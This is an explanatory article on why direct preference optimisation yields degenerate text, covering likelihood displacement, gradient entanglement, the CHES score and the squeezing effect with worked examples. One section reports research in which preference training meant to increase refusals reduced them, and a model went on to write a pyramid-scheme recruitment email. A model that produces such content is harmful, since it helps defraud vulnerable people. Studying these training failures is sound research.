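# Degenerate outputs from direct preference optimisation: repeated words, language switches and broken formatting

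## What does direct preference optimisation train a model to do, and what are its degenerate outputs?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses. Each pair contains a better response, called the chosen response, and a worse response to the same prompt, called the rejected response. Training widens the gap between the probabilities the model gives to the two. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) presented the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and many developers of openly released models have used it since.

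Models trained this way sometimes produce text that fails as text. It may repeat, change language or break its own syntax, as in these invented examples:

- One word repeats until the answer reaches its length limit. Invented example, in reply to a request for a soup recipe: "Chop the onions, then stir stir stir stir stir stir stir …"
- The language changes midway through a sentence. Invented example, in reply to a question in English: "The library opens at nine, aber am Sonntag bleibt sie geschlossen."
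- A JSON object never closes. (JSON is a text format for data in which every opening bracket needs a closing one.) Invented example, complete as the model left it: {"city": "Oslo", "country": "Norway", "rivers": ["Akerselva", "Alna"

Output like this is degenerate whatever its content. A fluent answer is not degenerate, even if it is wrong or long-winded. For example, when Rafailov and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model "what is 7 plus 2", it answered nine and then rambled, in readable English, about an "arithmetic-prefix method" it had apparently invented.

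Degenerate outputs are puzzling because they can appear even when the training statistics look good. The explanation starts with the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, and what it doesn't measure.

### Tokens, probabilities and answer pairs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The probabilities always add up to one, so lowering the probability of one token raises the combined probability of the others.

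The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each of which depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. This product shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of about two in ten billion. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually follows, and it raises the probability of given example answers. SFT gives the model good answers to imitate but cannot mark an answer as bad. Preference pairs provide that information. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these pairs to fit a separate reward model, which scores any answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then samples answers from the language model and raises the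 probability of those that score well, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

DPO needs neither the reward model nor the sampling. It starts from a model that has usually been through SFT and keeps a frozen copy of it, called the reference model. It measures every change in probability against this copy.

The answers in the pairs can be on-policy, meaning sampled from the model being trained, or off-policy, meaning taken from another source. ("Policy" is the field's word for a model regarded as a distribution over answers.) Rafailov and colleagues used both. For an experiment on film reviews, they sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings from their own SFT model. For summaries of Reddit posts, they reused human comparisons of outputs from a different model. Their dialogue data, 170,000 conversations, came from a model they could not identify, so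 they first fine-tuned on the chosen responses to make those responses more typical of the reference model's output. Strictly speaking, even pairs sampled from the model being trained stop being on-policy once training has changed it.

DPO remains in use, mostly as one stage among several. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 Think and Instruct models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the DPO data for Olmo 3 held 125,000 pairs built on a rule of thumb about which model gives the better answer, 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 judged from a pool of 23 open models, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. That data is largely off-policy. *Ministral 3* (2026) instead describes an online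 form of DPO, run after reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scored the model's own fresh answers. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that Apertus 1.5 8B also has a DPO stage after reinforcement learning. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, lists SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2 as other recent users of DPO, and calls it "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model".

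### From a reward objective to a loss on pairs

Rafailov and colleagues started from the objective that RLHF already had. Fix one prompt. Write π(y) for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer y, ref(y) for the reference model's probability, and R(y) for the reward. RLHF looks for the model that maximises

average of R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ ref)

where the average runs over answers sampled from π. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y)/ref(y)) over those same answers. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as π moves probability onto answers that are rare under the reference. Beta (β) sets the price of moving away.

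This problem has an exact solution:

π\*(y) = ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The solution, π\*, multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that rises with the answer's reward. It then divides by Z, the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. This is the best π because the objective equals β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π and π\* are the same.

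As a recipe this is useless, because nobody can sum over every possible text to get Z. The step that made DPO possible was to read the formula backwards, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model:

R(y) = β log(π\*(y)/ref(y)) + β log Z

Preferences enter through the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons. It puts the chance that a rater prefers the chosen answer y⁺ to the rejected answer y⁻ at σ(R(y⁺) − R(y⁻)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Now substitute the backwards formula for both rewards. Each contains the same term β log Z, and the subtraction removes it. What remains depends on a single quantity, the margin:

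m = log(π(y⁺)/ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/ref(y⁻))

The margin measures how much more log probability the chosen answer has gained, relative to the reference model, than the rejected one. The DPO loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(β m)

and training minimises its average over the dataset. At the start the model and its reference are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Developers usually also watch preference accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin.

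The method takes little compute because Z cancels. But Z was also the term in the derivation that included the answers that appear in no pair, so the loss for a pair no longer contains them.

The gradient of the loss shows what each training step does. (A gradient is the direction in which a change to the model's parameters raises a quantity fastest; training steps the opposite way.)

gradient = −β · σ(−β m) · [ ∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻) ]

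The two terms in brackets push up the log probability of the chosen answer and push down that of the rejected one, with the same coefficient. The weight in front of the brackets, σ(−β m), is 0.5 at the start of training, approaches 1 for a pair that the model ranks badly wrong, and falls towards 0 as the margin grows. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that are still in the wrong order.

The weight fades slowly, though. At a beta of 0.1, the default in the original paper, the weight is still 0.41 after the model has multiplied its chosen-to-rejected probability ratio by 40. It drops to 0.01 when the log-ratio margin reaches about 46, which means the ratio has grown by a factor of about 10²⁰. Over an answer of 460 tokens, that is only a tenth of a unit of log probability per token.

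Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with unlikelihood training, which has no such weight. It simply raises the log probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. On Reddit summaries, it produced a few sensible words and then repeated "when" to the end of the sample. They blamed unconstrained minimisation of likelihood and left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue tests. This failure came from unlikelihood training, not DPO, but DPO also pushes down the probability of the rejected answer, and the weight only softens that push.

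### What the loss leaves free

A small example shows how little the margin pins down. Suppose that a prompt has one chosen answer, one rejected answer and a mass of other answers that nobody rated. The reference model gives them 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50. Here are two policies that DPO might arrive at:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Everything else | Chosen ÷ rejected | Loss at beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
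| Reference | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.693 |
| Policy A | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.939 | 60 | 0.526 |
| Policy B | 0.50 | 0.00833 | 0.4917 | 60 | 0.526 |

Both policies multiply the chosen-to-rejected ratio by 40, so they have the same margin, loss and gradient weight, and both count as correct in the preference accuracy. A developer would hope for Policy B. Policy A cuts the chosen answer's probability to a fifth of what it was and puts 94% of its probability on answers that nobody rated. A fall in the probability of chosen responses while the loss improves is called likelihood displacement.

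*C2-DPO* (2025) describes the loss as one equation with two unknown probabilities, whose solutions form a line that extends down to the point where both are zero. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) considers the extreme case, in which the rejected answer's probability has fallen to zero and the loss is at its minimum whatever probability the chosen answer still has. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call the defect likelihood underdetermination. Changing the log probabilities of both answers by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. For instance, dividing the reference model's probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20 by five gives 0.06 and 0.04, so 90% of the probability is now on other outputs, but the loss is still 0.693.

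This seems odd because DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model close to the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in DPO, present through the reference model. This is true of the exact optimum in the derivation, where every possible answer has a known reward. The finite training loss includes only the answers in the preference dataset, so it does not guarantee the same control over KL.

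If policy A spreads its 0.939 probability over the unrated answers in the same proportions as the reference, the backwards formula shows that it is exactly optimal for a reward that scores those answers 0.22 higher than the chosen one. Policy B is exactly optimal for a reward that scores them 0.05 lower than the chosen one. Both rewards agree with the only comparison in the dataset, so the data can't determine which is right.

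The loss also doesn't depend on how policy A distributes that 0.939. If the policy keeps the reference's proportions, its KL divergence from the reference is about 0.49. If it puts the whole 0.939 on one string to which the reference gave a probability of one in a million, such as a single word repeated to the length limit, the divergence is about 12.8. The RLHF objective would subtract 0.05 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, but the DPO loss is 0.526 in both.

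*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar case with three possible answers to compare DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. The reference model assigns zero probability to the third answer, and the preference data include only the other two. A policy that assigns 0.1 to the chosen answer, 0 to the rejected one and 0.9 to the third still minimises the DPO loss. PPO cannot produce this policy, because its KL penalty is infinite if the policy assigns any probability to an answer that has zero probability under the reference model. Softmax models never assign exactly zero, so the case is more extreme than any in practice, but the penalty is still large when the reference probability is tiny.

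They also trained small networks on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, where the preference pairs covered only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model in the same experiment also scored uncovered responses inaccurately, so RLHF shares the weakness of learning from few comparisons. PPO differs from DPO in that it computes the penalty on answers the model is currently generating, so a model that drifted towards strange strings would be penalised as soon as it sampled them.

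Guo and colleagues derive the same gap algebraically. They show that the DPO loss, taken over all possible pairs, has the same gradient as the sum of two terms. The first raises or lowers each answer's log probability according to how often raters prefer it to others. The second does not depend on the ratings and penalises any pair of answers whose probabilities have changed by different factors. Over all pairs, the second term is zero only if the model equals its reference, so it anchors the model to that reference. Over a single pair, it is zero whenever the two answers change by the same factor, even if both become five times less likely. On this account, the problem comes more from computing the anchor over so few answers than from comparing answers.

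The loss also has no term that would raise the probability of an excellent answer that appears in none of the pairs, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues. Since the margin measures change relative to the reference, a low loss does not guarantee that the model ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one. Suppose the reference gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.40. Multiplying the ratio of chosen to rejected by 40 lowers the loss to 0.526, but only makes the two answers equally likely. When the reference favours the rejected answer, a policy can keep favouring it and still achieve a low loss, which *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes as a negative target margin.

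The toy example exaggerates the problem in one respect, because a 94% share of probability on unrated answers would not be alarming in itself in a real model. Any particular long answer has a tiny probability, so nearly all of the probability lies on unrated answers before training begins, and most of those are good text. It matters more whether the unrated answers that gain probability during training are sensible paraphrases of the chosen response or strings that no reader would accept.

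There is also evidence that DPO need not drift far. In their film-review experiment, Rafailov and colleagues measured the KL divergence directly while varying beta from 0.05 to 5, and DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence. The setting was favourable, with a small model (GPT-2-large), short prompts and pairs sampled from the model's own starting point, but the result does show that the loss permits policy A without requiring it. Which policy a run ends up with depends on how the two pushes act through the shared parameters, which set the probability of every answer, rated or not.

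## Why can the chosen answer become less likely while the loss improves?

Each DPO training step combines an update towards the chosen answer with an update away from the rejected one, and both change the same parameters. When the two answers depend on those parameters in similar ways, the update away from the rejected answer also lowers the probability of the chosen one. The chosen answer can then become less likely overall, which is called likelihood displacement.

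Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They say it has occurred if the average log probability of the chosen responses is lower at the end of a training run than at the start. They call it benign if the responses that become more likely are as good as the chosen one, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite.

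### When both answers fall together

Write g⁺ for the gradient of the chosen answer's log probability and g⁻ for the gradient of the rejected answer's. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, estimate what one small DPO step does to each answer:

change in log π(y⁺) ≈ c · ( ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻ )

change in log π(y⁻) ≈ c · ( g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖² )

The positive number c is the step size times the weight β · σ(−β m). The inner product g⁺·g⁻ is positive when a parameter change that raises the probability of one answer tends to raise the other's too. Subtracting the second line from the first gives c · ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is positive unless g⁺ = g⁻. So a small enough step widens the margin, whether each answer's probability rises or falls.

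There are three possible outcomes. If the inner product is smaller than both squared lengths, the chosen answer rises and the rejected answer falls, as developers would hope. If it is larger than ‖g⁺‖² but smaller than ‖g⁻‖², both answers fall, and the rejected one falls faster. For example, if the squared lengths are 4 and 9 and the inner product is 5, the chosen answer changes by −1c and the rejected one by −4c, so the margin grows by 3c. If the inner product is larger than ‖g⁻‖² but smaller than ‖g⁺‖², both answers rise, and the chosen one rises faster.

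Yuan and colleagues call this coupling of the two gradients "gradient entanglement". When they trained on a dataset of Reddit summaries, the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both rose in a Mistral 7B run and both fell in a Llama-3 8B run, while the margin between them grew in each. They often found that the rejected answer's gradient was larger, which would explain why a joint fall is seen more often than a joint rise.

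### One prompt and a one-token answer

Earlier researchers had blamed likelihood displacement on limited model capacity, interference between training examples, long answers, or the SFT stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested whether any of these is necessary. They asked models whether they would say a given statement, a question that a single token can answer. After a round of SFT, they ran 100 DPO steps on one prompt with one pair of tokens, at a beta of 0.1. They did this ten times for each pair, each time with a randomly chosen prompt, and discarded every run in which the loss rose at any step.

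| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall of the chosen token | Chosen token at step 100, against the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | up by 0.18 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | behind " No" and " no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | up by 0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | up by 0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | behind " yes" and "yes" |
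| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | up by 0.86 |

The falls are the largest drops between any two steps, averaged over runs, so they can start from a peak reached during training rather than from the initial value. In OLMo-1B, for example, the probability of Yes started at about 0.09, rose to 0.96 and then fell to 0.27, which is still three times its starting value. In four of the six set-ups, the chosen token was more likely at step 100 than at the start, so they do not meet the strict definition of displacement, which compares the end of training with the beginning. In the other two, different spellings of the same word had become more likely than the chosen token.

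The most striking case is OLMo-1B trained to prefer No over Never. After five steps, the probability of Yes, the opposite answer, had risen by 0.40 on average, and Yes was among the three tokens that gained most in all eight usable runs. This is catastrophic displacement, but it didn't last. By step 25, " no" (lower case, with a space in front) had gained 0.90 and " No" another 0.09, which left almost nothing for any other token. At step 100, these two variants of the preferred answer had gained 0.40 and 0.44.

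That final state is benign because " no" means the same as "No", but " no" is a slightly malformed way to begin an answer. The two categories sort outputs by meaning, and the fault in a degenerate output is in its form, so benign displacement can still degrade the text.

The chosen answer can become less likely even without the SFT stage. When the experimenters skipped it and trained Llama-3-8B to prefer Sure over Yes, the probability of Sure dropped from 0.99 to nearly zero at one point. The probability of the token " certain" had risen by 0.93 by step 25, but by step 100 the probability was back on Sure. The chosen answer also became less likely in runs with identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, although some of the falls were tiny. In a few runs, the tokens that gained the most probability included foreign-language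 ones, mostly with minute changes.

### How a push against Never can raise Yes

A model computes a token's logit as the dot product of its internal state h, which depends on the prompt, and the token's unembedding vector W. When each answer is a single token, the chosen token (with unembedding W⁺) and the rejected token (W⁻) have the same softmax denominator. It cancels when one log probability is subtracted from the other, so the margin is (W⁺ − W⁻)·h plus a constant. Moving h in the direction W⁺ − W⁻ therefore increases the margin faster than moving it in any other direction.

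This movement changes every other logit too. If h moves along W⁺ − W⁻, the difference between the chosen and rejected unembeddings, the logit of a third token z changes in proportion to W_z·(W⁺ − W⁻). The softmax subtracts the same amount from every logit to get log probabilities, so among the tokens outside the pair, those with the largest W_z·(W⁺ − W⁻) gain the most. This is Theorem 2 of Razin and colleagues.

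Their Theorem 1 gives the rate at which the chosen token's own log probability changes. Up to a positive factor, it is

M − (1 − π⁺ + π⁻) · W⁺·W⁻ − Σ π(z) · W_z·(W⁺ − W⁻)

where π⁺ and π⁻ are the current probabilities of the chosen and the rejected token, and the sum runs over all other tokens. M is never negative and collects the effects that help the chosen token. The second term hurts it when the chosen and rejected unembeddings point the same way, as they might for two words of similar meaning. The third hurts it when tokens that are already likely lie in the direction of the difference.

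An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows the effect. Let the first coordinate stand for agreement. Give No the unembedding (−1, 2), Never (−3, 1) and Yes (3, 1), and let the internal state be (0.1, 1). The difference between No and Never is (2, 1). Its first coordinate is positive because Never is even more negative than No, so moving away from Never also means moving towards agreement. The product of this difference with the unembedding is 7 for Yes, 0 for No and −5 for Never. The three terms of Theorem 1 come to 4.55 − 3.11 − 2.08, or about −0.63, so No must fall. One step of size 0.1 gives these probabilities:

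| | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.541 | 0.163 | 0.297 | 0 |
| After a step on the unembeddings and the internal state | 0.469 | 0.068 | 0.463 | 0.73 |
| After a step on the unembeddings alone | 0.574 | 0.141 | 0.285 | 0.20 |

The full step more than halves the probability of Never, so the margin grows and the loss improves. But most of the gain in probability goes to Yes, and the chosen answer, No, becomes less likely.

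In the last row the internal state stays frozen, and the probability of No rises. Razin and colleagues prove in their Proposition 3 that the chosen token's probability cannot fall when training on one pair of single tokens changes only the unembeddings. Yuan and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a model with frozen internal states whose starting probability is spread evenly over a set of tokens. In that model, the gradients for the chosen and rejected tokens have a negative inner product, so the chosen token rises and the rejected one falls. The result also limits what can be attributed to the squeezing effect, in which pushing down an unlikely token moves probability towards the most likely one. In this frozen setting, the upward push on the chosen token cancels the damage from squeezing.

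Real unembeddings have the geometry that the example needs. For every pair in the main experiment, the component of W⁺ − W⁻ perpendicular to the chosen token's unembedding was longer than the component along it. For No and Never in Gemma-2B, the lengths were 3.14 and 0.16, so the internal state moved almost perpendicular to No's unembedding. Yet the probability of No fell by at most 0.21 there and finished far above its starting point. The theorems describe the instantaneous change given the current vectors, which themselves change during training.

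Razin and colleagues show, again for one-token answers, that training on one prompt's preference pair can make another prompt's chosen token less likely, even if the two pairs share no tokens. The model's internal states for different prompts tend to point in similar directions, so a step that raises the probability of "Sure" for one prompt also raises it for others, partly by lowering the probability of their own chosen answers.

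### Longer answers

Most preference pairs consist of whole paragraphs, so the effect of training depends on where the two answers differ. Yuan and colleagues analyse a pair that is identical except for one token in the middle, using a simplified model whose logits can be adjusted directly. A training step leaves the probabilities of the tokens before the difference unchanged and raises the probability of the chosen token. The shared tokens that follow become less likely in the chosen answer if each was at least as likely after the chosen token as after the rejected one.

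The chosen answer can become less likely because training raises the probability of each shared token in the chosen answer and lowers it in the rejected answer, where the context is very similar. The gradient is larger where the model is less sure of the token, assumed here to be the rejected answer, so the token becomes less likely in both answers. Suppose that the two words that differ start out equally likely, and that each later token has a probability of 0.9 in the chosen answer and 0.7 in the rejected one, with a single alternative token taking the rest. Per unit of step size, the chosen answer gains 1 in log probability at the word that differs and loses 0.04 at each later token. With more than 25 shared tokens after that word, the chosen answer as a whole becomes less likely.

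An experiment with GPT-2 small tested this on a sentiment task. When the answers were just "Positive" or "Negative", the chosen answer's log probability rose. It fell when both answers continued with the word "sentiment", and fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients of the two contrasting words pointed in opposing directions, while those of identical words were closely aligned. However, in the runs with added words, the chosen answer's log probability fell even though the measured gradients did not meet the condition for a fall. The proposed explanation is that the small-step approximation is too loose. The experiment therefore supports the qualitative claim about shared tokens better than the exact inequality.

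Ordinary pairs rarely differ in a single word. For these, Razin and colleagues extend their theorem to sequences, where the internal state changes after every token. Products between the internal states of the chosen and the rejected answer now mostly push the chosen answer down, and products among the chosen answer's own states mostly push it up. Each product has a coefficient between −2 and 2. Since more than 69% of these coefficients were positive on average in the models and datasets they examined, they replaced them all with 1. The result is the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

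CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ is the sum of the internal states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected answer. A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly, and it should go with a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data, with no training.

To test the score, they ranked pairs from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and took five subsets of 512 pairs each: the lowest scores, the highest, and those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They then trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on each subset separately. The higher a subset's score, the more displacement it caused. High-scoring pairs severely reduced the chosen answers' log probability, while low-scoring pairs made the chosen answers more likely. The pattern held on a second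 dataset, AlpacaFarm. Neither edit distance (the number of changes that turn one answer into the other) nor the similarity of the two final internal states predicted displacement. Edit distance may still matter for near-identical pairs like those in the GPT-2 experiment, but such pairs are unusual in a general dataset.

Part of the score's success may come from answer length. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the products between internal states on UltraFeedback were positive, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms and raises the score. One of the lowest-scoring pairs answered a request for a crab bisque recipe, with 508 tokens in the chosen answer and 16 in the rejected one. The percentile test used the score without correcting for length, so it does not show how much of the score's success comes from length.

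### Training to refuse, and refusing less

The same paper includes an experiment with complete answers in which displacement did obvious harm. Razin and colleagues tried to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests more often. They took about 370 training prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and sampled two answers to each from the model being trained. They used a judge model to label each answer as a refusal or not, and treated refusals as better. If both answers had the same label, they used a reward model to choose the better one.

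After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. One training pair consisted of two refusals by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. After being trained to prefer one refusal over the other, the model wrote the email.

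For over 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, which resembles training a model to prefer "No" over "Never". Pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have higher length-corrected CHES scores than mixed pairs. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of two compliant answers. The researchers used the largest learning rate that still reduced the loss, and a smaller one might have lowered the refusal rate less.

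The researchers then repeated the training with only the 5% of pairs that had the lowest length-corrected scores, about 18 pairs. This time the refusal rate rose, and by more than when they kept all the pairs and added an SFT term, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen answer. Using fewer pairs could explain why training did not make the models worse, but it does not by itself explain why they improved.

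The log probabilities complicate the story:

| Training | Change for chosen answers, Gemma-2B-IT | Change for chosen answers, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose most |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |

Filtering reduced the displacement, but the chosen refusals still became much less likely. The models refused more often anyway, presumably because the probability went to other refusals. With the SFT term, the chosen answers became more likely, but the refusal rate improved less than with filtering. A falling log probability for the chosen answers, which developers can see in the training statistics, is therefore a poor measure of harm on its own.

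### Answers that appear in no pair

A third account, *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025), follows training for longer and focuses on answers outside the data. It describes three tendencies of DPO: the rejected answer's probability drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing that answer, and probability spreads to unseen answers.

One explanation starts from the derivatives of the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two answers. The derivative for the rejected answer is larger than the one for the chosen answer by a factor of π(y⁺)/π(y⁻). If the chosen answer has a probability of 0.5 and the rejected answer 0.005, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to a small absolute change in the rejected answer's probability. As that probability approaches zero, the derivative for the rejected answer grows without limit and the one for the chosen answer vanishes.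 On this view, the loss stops controlling the chosen answer's probability, which then falls along with the rejected answer's because the two answers share many tokens.

The exploding-derivative argument depends on measuring absolute changes in probability. In log probabilities, the upward push on the chosen answer and the downward push on the rejected one have coefficients of equal size, and both shrink as the margin grows. Log probabilities describe softmax models much better, since changing a logit by a given amount barely moves a probability that is already tiny. The exploding derivative therefore can't explain why both answers become less likely unless they are also coupled through shared parameters, which is central to the explanations given by Yuan and colleagues and by Razin and colleagues.

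Yan and colleagues support their account with a toy model, a small network that maps 4 prompts to probabilities over 10 possible answers. Four answers serve as chosen responses, four as rejected ones, and two never appear in the training pairs. The chosen and rejected answers each start with a probability of 0.12. Early in training, the chosen answers become more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Later, the chosen answers also become less likely, and their probability moves to the two unseen answers, although nothing in the preference data favours those two.

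The toy model trains on the same few pairs for up to 2,000 epochs, whereas developers usually run DPO for about one. The researchers acknowledge this and say the toy model amplifies effects that are weaker and harder to see in practice. They also varied the starting probabilities to imitate on-policy data (0.12) and off-policy data (0.02). With both answers on-policy, the best answer peaked at about 0.6 and the unseen answers gained little probability.

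A test of the same four combinations on real models used mathematics problems, with GPT-4 grading the solutions. When Baichuan2-13B trained on its own answers, the share of solutions with full marks rose from 32.2% to 37.1%. When both answers in each pair came from elsewhere, it fell to 26.8%. The larger Baichuan2-33B improved in both cases, from 44.5% to 47.5% with its own answers and to 46.6% with answers from elsewhere. On-policy data gave better results at both sizes, but fully off-policy pairs harmed only the smaller model.

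According to all three papers, similarity between the two answers makes the chosen one more likely to lose probability. The formula of Yuan and colleagues is the most general, and the theorems of Razin and colleagues expand the same inner product in terms of unembeddings and internal states. Yuan and colleagues also explain which tokens within an answer lose probability. Razin and colleagues add a way to find the responsible pairs and a rule for which tokens gain probability. For one-token answers, their Theorem 2 shows that the gains have a definite direction, whereas Yan and colleagues write that the probability disperses randomly among unseen answers. The toy model can't show which is right because its two unseen answers have no meaning to compare with that of the chosen ones.

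The direction is much harder to work out for full-length answers. Razin and colleagues derive a formula for the change in any response's log probability, but it contains coefficients whose signs they could not determine for responses in general. They say it is difficult to describe what kinds of responses will gain probability, and leave the question to future work. They also do not claim that catastrophic displacement happens in every DPO run, since many developers have used the method successfully.

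The theory therefore does not by itself predict degenerate text. It is consistent with the model producing one repeated word or a good paraphrase. In the refusal experiment, the published examples show refusals replaced by fluent, well-organised replies to harmful requests. DPO can even improve the form of an answer: when Yan and colleagues trained Baichuan2-33B to write poems to strict rules, its score for the correct number of lines rose from 0.75 to 0.93. An explanation of why a model repeats a word or leaves a bracket open must also show what makes those particular outputs likely to gain probability.

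## Why does the model get stuck on one word?

Language models repeated themselves before DPO existed. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues published *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* in 2020, three years before the DPO paper, and Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues published unlikelihood training as a treatment for repetition the same year. Liquid AI, a developer of small language models, summarises this earlier work in its July 2026 post *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*: training on likelihood alone, without preference pairs, can leave a model with too much probability on repeats and frequent words.

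Current models still get stuck in loops. Liquid AI found loops in 10.2% of the answers that an early checkpoint of its LFM2.5-2.6B model gave to hard mathematics and coding problems. For Qwen3.5-4B, the rate was 22.9% when the model always picked the most likely token. The company does not trace either figure to a stage of training. We can therefore learn little about DPO from a model that loops after it, unless somebody also measured the looping before that stage.

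The usual measure of repetition is the n-gram repetition rate, the share of runs of n consecutive tokens in a text that duplicate an earlier run. If "stir" is one token, ten copies of it contain seven runs of four tokens, six of which are duplicates, so the four-gram repetition rate is 86%. Another common measure is the share of answers that reach the length limit, but this also includes answers that are long without being repetitive. Liquid AI counts a loop when a passage repeats at least four times over at least 60 characters. The repeated unit can be a sentence, a word or a single symbol, like the endless asterisks one forum user reported from a DPO run.

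### The squeezing effect

When both answers in a pair become less likely, other outputs must become more likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, proposed that the probability moves to the token that was already the most likely. They call this the squeezing effect.

The model's tendency to get stuck on one word follows from the softmax. Suppose a gradient step acts directly on the logits to make a rejected token less likely. The step lowers that token's logit by η(1 − π⁻), where η is the step size and π⁻ is the token's current probability. It also raises the logit of every other token z by η · π(z). The logit of a token with probability 0.60 therefore rises six times as much as that of a token with probability 0.10.

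Take an invented example in which a model is completing "Simmer until the sauce is". It gives "thick" a probability of 0.60, "smooth" 0.25, "glossy" 0.10 and "brown" 0.05. A step of size 2 against "brown" changes the four logits by +1.2, +0.5, +0.2 and −1.9. Multiplying each probability by e to the power of its change, and dividing by the new total of 2.534, gives the second row of this table:

| | thick | smooth | glossy | brown |
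|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| After one push against "brown" | 0.786 | 0.163 | 0.048 | 0.003 |
| After a second push against "brown" | 0.931 | 0.055 | 0.013 | 0.0001 |
| After one push against "thick" instead | 0.314 | 0.480 | 0.142 | 0.064 |

The first push raises the probability of "thick" by 0.186. Only 0.047 of that comes from the rejected word, "brown", and the rest comes from "smooth" and "glossy", which weren't rejected. By the second push, "brown" has almost no probability left, yet "thick" gains another 0.145.

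For a small step, the rule for any token other than the rejected one is

change in log π(z) ≈ η · ( π(z) + π⁻ − S )

where S is the sum of the squares of all the token probabilities. In the example S is 0.435, so a token needs a probability above 0.385 to gain anything, and only "thick" has that much. The bar rises when the distribution is more peaked, because S is larger, and when the rejected token is less likely. If one token holds 0.9 and the rejected token is very rare, the bar is at least about 0.8 and no other token can clear it.

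In the last row, training lowers the probability of a likely token, and all the other tokens become more probable. This is why Ren and Sutherland expect more trouble from off-policy data. A model's own answers consist mostly of tokens to which it gives high probability, whereas a rejected answer from another source can contain many improbable ones.

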